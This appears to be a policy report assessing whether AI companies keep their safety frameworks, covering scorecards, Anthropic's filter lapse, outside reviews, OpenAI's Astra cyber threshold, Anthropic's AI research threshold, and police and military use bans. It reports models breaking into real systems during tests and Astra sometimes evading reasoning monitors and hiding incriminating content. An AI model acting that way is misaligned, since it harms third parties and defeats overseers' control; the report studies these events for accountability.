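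Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to B- in the 2026 edition, although between the two editions the company dropped its general promise to pause. The 2026 edition recommended that Anthropic reverse that decision. The graders may have thought that the new risk reports and outside reviews made up for the dropped promise. The panel also gained a member, and with so few graders, one person's opinion can change a letter grade. A drop of only 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28, lowered OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C.

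At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. This promise is simpler to check because anyone can see whether a framework exists, but a company can keep it with a very weak one, as Cohere did. Stelling and colleagues list 12 companies that published a framework and six that didn't: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed but appear in neither group. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

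| Scorecard | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Adherence to the White House promises, as far as companies disclose it | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Quality of the promises in safety frameworks | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | A mixture of promises and behaviour | C+ | C | C | D+ |
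| Count of Seoul signatories | Adherence to one promise, to publish a framework | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The scorecards disagree most about Google and Meta. SaferAI put Meta just ahead because Meta's framework describes threats more concretely and commits the company to more monitoring after release, while Google's framework often leaves measures to Google's discretion. AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also counts factors such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its framework grades but had its own experts do the scoring, and they put Google slightly ahead. A difference of one percentage point is too small to show which framework is better, because each score depends on someone's reading of the text.

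None of these methods is likely to reveal that a safeguard a company describes in public isn't switched on everywhere. The 2026 index listed Anthropic's classifiers, which block dangerous requests, among the industry's constructive efforts, although its experts thought those efforts were far from sufficient. Ten weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic disclosed that some of these classifiers had not been running for one group of users.

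### What Anthropic has admitted

Anthropic published its first list of shortfalls in October 2024, alongside the second version of its policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests may have understated what the model could do because they left out standard methods for drawing out its full abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The company also hadn't established a safety buffer, a margin meant to ensure that tests trigger a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk.

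The delay was trivial, but the other two shortfalls matter because they affect whether a reassuring test result can be trusted. The new version also loosened some of these rules. For example, it allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three. That may have been sensible, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But a company that kept testing every four months would go from breaking the rule to following it, so it would report fewer shortfalls without changing its practice.

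Anthropic disclosed a much more serious gap in August 2026, in its *Risk Report* (2026). It had first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, those filters did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors, or about 400,000 a day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security findings. The company revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons upward, though still no higher than "low". Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, because their identities are known. But if the policy's safeguards were supposed to cover contractors, Anthropic had been departing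 from its policy since the day the safeguards took effect.

To meet its goal of outdoing outside hackers, Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own filters. This wouldn't necessarily have exposed the gap, because such attacks test whether someone can get past a filter. Discovering that the filter is off for some accounts requires a more routine check, such as comparing a list of all account types with the logs.

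Anthropic was also slow to discover that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents, in which a misconfigured test environment run by another company had given the models internet access. The earliest took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office. The office also objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, which suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

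### What a rise in admitted lapses can mean

The number of lapses a company admits depends on how many occur, what share of them it finds and what share of those it discloses. Suppose a company has 10 lapses in a year, finds 40% of them and discloses half of those, so it admits two. The next year it has eight lapses, finds 75% of them and discloses all of those it finds, so it admits six. Its admissions have tripled although it is behaving better. But it would also have admitted six if its lapses had risen to 30 while it found and disclosed the same shares as before.

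The dates of the lapses can help to tell these cases apart. The filter gap began in May 2025, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic became more careless in the summer of 2026. It does show that the company's February 2026 risk rating was too favourable, because the rating relied on safeguards that weren't fully in place. Anthropic's checks also missed this large failure for 11 months, so the company may be missing others.

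In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi took the disclosures as moderately good news. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them. As thezvi acknowledges, this conclusion assumes that the company isn't leaving out the worst ones. A company that chooses what to disclose could gain a reputation for honesty by admitting to moderate failures while keeping quiet about serious ones.

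Counting admissions is an even worse way to compare companies, because a company that publishes no reports of this kind would rank above one that publishes 186 pages. If critics and customers hold every admission against a company, they give it a reason to look less carefully for lapses.

### Third-party compliance reviews

An outside reviewer with access to internal records could find lapses that a company has missed or concealed. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review assesses whether the company follows its framework, and an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough, so a company could pass either one and fail the other.

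METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to adequacy reviews, since they mainly assess whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk are justified. The terms of these reviews limit what reviewers can uncover. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a reviewer who reads only the company's report can spot a weak argument much more easily than a failure the company hasn't noticed. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

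Homewood and colleagues set out options ranging from a light review to a thorough one:

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with experts in the field |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company says it governs itself | Also internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a detailed list of controls and test each one |
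| Published result | Only that a review took place | A summary report |
| After a breach | No delay to any project | Delay certain steps until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

A review's method can determine whether it finds a lapse. A reviewer could turn a promise to filter dangerous requests into a specific control, such as "the filter is on for every type of account", and then ask for the logs. This might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filtering for contractors within a year. A minimalist reviewer would have read that Anthropic had filters and checked no further.

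Reviews also take up managers' time, smaller companies may not be able to afford them, and reviewers may leak sensitive information or store it unsafely. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest reducing the risk by limiting what each reviewer can see and tracking which files they open.

They expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research in other settings shows that employees perform better when they anticipate an audit. The results of certifying Responsible Care are less encouraging. Vague wording could undermine reviews of safety frameworks too, because a reviewer can't find a breach of a clause that says a company "may consider" pausing.

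Outside reviews could still be valuable for promises that depend on competitors' safeguards, such as one of Anthropic's remaining duties to delay. Without such reviews, it is hard to see where strong evidence of those safeguards would come from. By mid-2025, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

### Staff who report problems

Employees can often spot a lapse long before an annual reviewer does. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the officer responsible for the policy, or to the board if the report concerned that officer. Anthropic also publishes its policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation alongside the framework, so outsiders can read the reporting rules, but they need other evidence to judge whether staff trust those rules.

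OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to judge such cases from outside. The company announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

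The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether that happened. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, especially if they don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator. Homewood and colleagues had already listed self-censorship by employees as an obstacle to outside reviews. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator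 which subjects staff can discuss freely.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and to show by the end of the month that they had hired outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

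At its first meeting, the administration's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. How useful the audits are will depend on what those standards require. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety team and a set of procedures would learn as little as the inspectors in Los Angeles did from complete search forms. An auditor who tests each safeguard against the company's own framework could find failures like Anthropic's filter gap.

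The accord is voluntary, like the promises of 2023, but its first deadline is much easier to check than a promise to protect model weights, because each of the six companies should be able to name its auditor in January.

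## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide what to do when a model reached one of their thresholds, or when they couldn't rule out that it had. Three cases are documented well enough to examine: the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the development of OpenAI's Astra in August 2026, and Anthropic's use of its own models to speed up AI research.

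### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the company couldn't show that a new model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply its ASL-3 safeguards.

After testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. On 22 May it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, which combined tighter security for the model's weights with filters that block requests for help with weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the lighter safeguards.

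So Anthropic followed its rule in a doubtful case, although it could have interpreted the doubt in its own favour. It also didn't use its exception for careless rivals. The burden of following the rule is harder to judge. Filters use computing power on every exchange they check, and they sometimes block a biologist with a legitimate question. But the safeguards were ready in time for the release, so there was no visible delay.

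Anthropic might have broken its rule if it hadn't narrowed its security standard eight days earlier to exclude more kinds of insiders. The filters also didn't run on contractors' exchanges until April 2026, The Next Web reported. Anthropic appeared in May 2025 to have kept its rule, but the later disclosures suggest that it only partly kept a rule it had recently loosened.

### What OpenAI's framework required for Astra

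OpenAI's decision about Astra came 15 months later and disrupted far more of its work. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model could reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

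OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a "Critical standard", which it had not yet written. It had no such model in 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. OpenAI had software to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running on this one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

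OpenAI described its monitoring in more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had mainly monitored the models its staff used internally and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, so a test could go unwatched. The framework may not have required more, because at the High level, one step below Critical, it called for safeguards against a misbehaving model only when OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI could therefore have followed that clause and still had the accident.

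### From "cannot rule out" to release

Less than a month passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding or decision | Effect on its work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | It can't rule out that Astra has Critical cyber ability | It pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | It announces changes to its framework | It has already paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run is on hold |
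| 28 August | It has put new safety and security requirements in place | It restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release | It still holds back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra | It limits access to advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI acted quickly on the first warning. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions with software tools) and said it would test the model with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI could be the first leading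 AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk.

The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research jobs were also still on hold on 18 August because they didn't meet the new security standard. OpenAI wrote that meeting the standard had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

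Monitoring also required continuing computing power and staff time. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

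OpenAI estimated that all this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A job that used to need 100 chips now needs about 120, so the same chips can do about 17% less of this work (1 − 100/120). Both figures apply only to the uses that OpenAI monitors.

How long the release was delayed is unknown, because OpenAI hadn't announced a date for Astra. The delay was about two and a half weeks if the company had planned to launch in mid-August, but customers may have waited almost no extra time if it had always planned to launch in September. Even then, its research slowed down.

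OpenAI also launched the model with restrictions and safety checks that a company concerned only with sales would have had reasons to avoid. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra was limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, with more advanced work blocked until OpenAI opened it to trusted users. OpenAI warned that the safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

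### Did OpenAI keep its rule?

There is a good case that OpenAI kept to its framework. It stopped some work when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before confirming that the level had been reached, and it told the public at once. To use the framework's exception for careless rivals, OpenAI would have had to acknowledge doing so publicly, and none of its posts about Astra does. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

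The timing gives one reason to doubt that OpenAI acted because of its framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks, but it didn't give exact dates. If the pause began around 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the incident, it would have ended before the company issued its warning about Astra on 7 August. In that case the framework's Critical clause can't have caused the pause, though it could still explain the later restrictions on Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, but it had just suffered an embarrassing failure, which gave it strong reasons to improve its security whatever its framework required.

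This makes the pause weaker evidence of commitment than it would have been without the incident. In the earlier invented example, keeping a costly rule raised an observer's confidence in a company from 50% to 75%. If an uncommitted company would slow down seven times in ten after a public break-in, instead of three times in ten, the observer's confidence rises only to 56%.

A bigger problem is that the halt clause required OpenAI to stop development only until it had *specified* suitable safeguards, and OpenAI was the one specifying them. On 7 August it already had new security requirements, and it paused only the Astra work that didn't meet them. If those requirements amounted to the Critical standard, the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. If they didn't, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra altogether, but it continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls.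 Outsiders can't tell which is true, because OpenAI's posts described the new measures in general terms and didn't identify a Critical standard or say when it had finished one.

The test for release was just as loose. OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it announced that they did in the same post that confirmed the Critical rating. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% isn't the share of attackers who would succeed, because OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals. But the framework set no figure that would have counted as a fail. AI Lab Watch had made this objection after the April 2025 revision. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment"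 because OpenAI hadn't said how confident it needed to be in its safeguards.

One of the safeguards, monitoring the model's written reasoning, had also become less dependable. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of the conditions behind the Hugging Face break-in, run without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but Astra might behave differently in situations the testers hadn't thought of.

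The framework probably affected what OpenAI did. Without a Critical threshold, OpenAI would have had less reason to announce on 7 August that its most valuable unreleased model might be dangerous, or to keep testing until it could give a definite answer. But the framework let OpenAI decide how much work to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough. It is hard to think of anything OpenAI might plausibly have done in those four weeks, other than ignoring the test results, that would clearly have breached it.

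### The rewritten framework

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, good behaviour and security throughout training as well as at release. Axios and Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's September post confirming the Critical rating still linked to the April 2025 revision, and the new version doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

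So OpenAI didn't loosen the published rule before releasing Astra. But in 2025 it had said that it expected, though it didn't promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it didn't do so. If OpenAI had written the Critical standard a year earlier, outsiders could have compared Astra's safeguards with a standard written before the company had a product to launch. The new framework will probably describe safeguards that OpenAI has already adopted for Astra, so Astra will meet it.

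Rewriting the framework may still improve it. The old version focused on a model's capabilities and its release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. If the new published text requires monitoring during such tests, people will be able to hold OpenAI to a practice that it could otherwise drop quietly.

The legal status of the halt clause is also uncertain. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's law and the European code. It applies the "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says also includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. As with Anthropic's two documents, a promise in the voluntary text may therefore not be legally binding.

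### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has been harder to apply than the other two because it concerns the work of a whole company, not just a model's answers to test questions. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its entry-level threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models were already scoring near the maximum on most of its tests and those tests could no longer settle the question.

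METR reviewed this argument in May, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported complete agreement that the model was below the threshold.

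Anthropic also told employees in the survey that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer than "Unlikely". Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that developers are often poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.

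METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research. Most of that evidence wasn't available when Anthropic released the model. The decision seems to have been right, but at the time the company had much weaker grounds for it than the phrase "none of the participants" suggested.

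METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. Even if people still chose the direction of research, AI could speed it up dramatically, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results. METR recommended tracking signs of this, such as spending on research and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. The review came about three months after the release, too late to affect it, and Anthropic had by then abolished the entry-level threshold. Anthropic had the right to block the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

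### Close to a doubling

Anthropic's remaining research threshold was mainly a matter of whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. The company's August risk report kept the danger from automated research at "low", but ai.rud.is noted that it did so "with noticeably less conviction". Over the next three months, the company and its reviewer described its position in several ways:

| Document | Position |
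| --- | --- |
| August risk report, public version | AI has sped up progress, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August risk report, private version | The best estimate is just under 2, and exceeding it is plausible |
| First amended stock market filing, early November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's review, 5 November | The private figures imply a factor of 1.97, and a crossing by 15 July is plausible |
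| Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | This model doesn't meet the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| Second amended filing, 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

At a factor of 1.97, a company makes in one year the progress that would once have taken it about 11 days less than two years (0.03 × 365). No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so it had an honest basis for saying "not yet". But the public version left out Anthropic's view that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, which was what readers most needed to know because the threshold was exactly 2.

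According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR objected to how confidently Anthropic had concluded that it was below the threshold, but did not catch the company breaking its policy.

METR also published a broader study of the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that model abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The likely range runs from a modest improvement to one far beyond the threshold.

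Readers can't check the estimate thoroughly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern when the danger is AI progress that outruns people's ability to control it. But redacting it also lets the company keep secret the evidence about whether its own rule applies.

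### What Anthropic had to do at the threshold

Anthropic's policy applies the threshold when the company observes or expects a doubling. Automated research must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to produce even more if it continues. Including expectations makes sense, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has accelerated, the company has already done the research behind it. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

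But a rule based on expectations gives the company more freedom over when to apply it. Anthropic could perhaps have justified the same determination in August, when its private estimate was just under 2, if it expected the trend to continue. The November filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Potential shareholders were the first to learn of the determination, possibly because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

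At the threshold, the policy calls for the following measures, some of which Anthropic had already started:

- recording critical AI development work, and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or by AI systems
- ambitious research on security
- systematic checks of whether models have harmful goals, partly by examining how they work internally
- testing its safeguards against misuse more effectively than outside hackers do
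- reporting its progress and findings in risk reports, subject to outside review.

The monitoring is meant to keep Anthropic from losing sight of processes that people would then find difficult to understand or control, a danger it described to investors. These measures take money and staff, but Anthropic can continue its research while introducing them. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old requirement for security against theft by states was gone, so the company could declare that it had met the threshold at a much lower cost than a year earlier.

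Beyond the 14-day wait described earlier, Anthropic has proposed a wider plan to control the pace of AI development, and in September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company told investors that it would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would follow the rest of the plan only if it applied across the industry. He also reads the filing to mean that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, a strict rule on automated research would require Anthropic to give up the core of the business it is asking investors to fund.

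Some critics thought Anthropic's declaration was overdue. Ajeya Cotra of METR had read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's findings and warned that AI might be able to improve itself without human help in less than a year. He credited Anthropic with giving METR unusual access, but supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company's evidence. A subpoena could let officials examine the company's forecasts without revealing them to competitors, as long as the officials kept them confidential.

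### What three cases at two companies can show

No company in the three cases ignored a threshold after admitting that a model had reached it or might have. This record is better than that of the police departments that arrested people on uncorroborated matches, but three cases are very few. If companies kept such rules only half the time, and the cases were independent, they would still keep all three one time in eight.

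The cases also come from companies that looked for a problem and announced what they found. A company that never tests for a dangerous ability, or always interprets an ambiguous result as a pass, won't appear among them. Even at Anthropic, outsiders learned how close the August estimate had been only because METR saw the private report. Other crossings seem to have burdened the companies too little to reveal much. OpenAI, for example, has treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026 and has kept releasing them, with stronger safeguards each time.

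None of the companies had to give up a model or let a competitor get far ahead. Opus 4 was released with its safeguards ready, Astra was released 27 days after the first warning, and the AI research threshold no longer carried a general duty to stop. In the terms of the earlier model, keeping the rule required a moderate sacrifice at most, partly because the companies had loosened the rules or left them vague. These cases therefore can't show whether the companies would have kept stricter promises.

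A company would face a harder test if safeguards for a finished model needed another six months while a rival was already selling something similar. OpenAI's monitoring will be an easier test, and it will come sooner. The monitors will continue to use computing power long after the publicity about Hugging Face has faded. If OpenAI writes the requirement into its new framework and an auditor confirms a year later that the monitors are still running on every test, that will be better evidence of commitment than the two-week pause.

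## Company bans on police and military uses

Besides safety frameworks, technology companies have written rules about their customers, such as bans on selling a technology to the police or letting an army use it in weapons. Outsiders can often judge whether a company has kept such a ban without interpreting ambiguous test results. But the company has to turn away a willing customer, who may fight back.

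### Facial recognition for the police

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, protests against racism in policing spread across the United States. Between 8 and 11 June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each limited their sales of facial recognition.

IBM went furthest. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software (Meyer, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, 2020). IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology (Peters, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, 2020).

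Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company said it hoped a year would give Congress enough time to regulate the technology, which lawmakers seemed ready to do. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then said the company wouldn't sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights", according to *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020).

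Congress passed no such law within the year. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely on 18 May 2021, about three weeks before it was due to end, according to a news release from the ACLU of Washington (2021). Microsoft had set a condition instead of an end date, and Congress still hasn't met it.

Besides the protests, Amazon faced other pressure over its sales of Rekognition to the police. The ACLU (2020) had revealed the sales two years earlier and had campaigned against them ever since. Researchers had found racial and gender bias in the software, and some investors wanted the sales to stop, as Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* describes. Other campaigners called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt", according to *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (Thorbecke, 2020).

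The companies gave up little money through these bans. Microsoft said it wasn't selling facial recognition to American police departments at the time, The Hill reported in *Microsoft will not sell facial recognition tech to police without federal law*. CNBC reported that IBM's facial recognition business didn't bring in significant revenue. One of Amazon's best-known police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month. The fact that the bans have lasted for years is weak evidence of commitment because the companies had little reason to drop them.

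Smith acknowledged that the bans would be less effective if other companies didn't adopt them too, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. Clearview AI and others kept selling to the police, so departments could easily buy the technology elsewhere.

### What the police bans left out

IBM's letter covered only "general purpose" software. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM replied that the system wasn't general-purpose and couldn't process video, so nobody could use it for mass surveillance. Campaigners thought the contract broke the promise. IBM's reading fits the letter's wording, but many people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition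 would not have expected it to build a face-matching system for the police.

When Amazon announced its moratorium on police use of facial recognition, it exempted organisations that use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children. Its service terms later defined the moratorium more narrowly, barring police departments from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations but allowing it in searches for missing people. Police could still use Rekognition to identify objects and text. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project to use Rekognition to find weapons, nudity and other details in images. It was unclear from the Justice Department's description whether the project included face comparison.

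Microsoft's promise covered police departments in the United States, but not federal agencies or foreign police. The ACLU soon published emails showing that, before the ban, Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency. Microsoft has since written the ban into its terms for customers and extended it. In 2024 it barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition, and police anywhere from using it for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras. These changes attracted much less attention than the original announcement.

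### Google's weapons pledge

Google wrote its ban because its staff protested against a military contract. In 2017 it had begun helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Around 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. Google had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year from such work.

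In June 2018 Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. It promised not to develop weapons or other technologies mainly intended to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". It also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

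Google faced a possible test of its principles within months. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit them. But it also lacked some of the necessary security certifications, and Amazon was the favourite to win, so Google may have given up only a small chance of getting the contract.

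On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of banned AI applications, which had been in place for more than six and a half years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together, including on national security. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

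Google's announcement gave reasons for updating the principles but didn't mention the removal of the weapons pledge, which reporters pointed out the same day. By this report's definition, this was a quiet revision, even though Google published the new text. Human Rights Watch said the change showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. The union representing some of Google's workers objected that the company hadn't consulted its staff about the decision.

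Google's argument about democracies supports doing some military work, which the old principles already allowed. The argument doesn't explain why the company dropped every limit on weapons instead of, for example, keeping one on weapons that choose their own targets.

By July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. They agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

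### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

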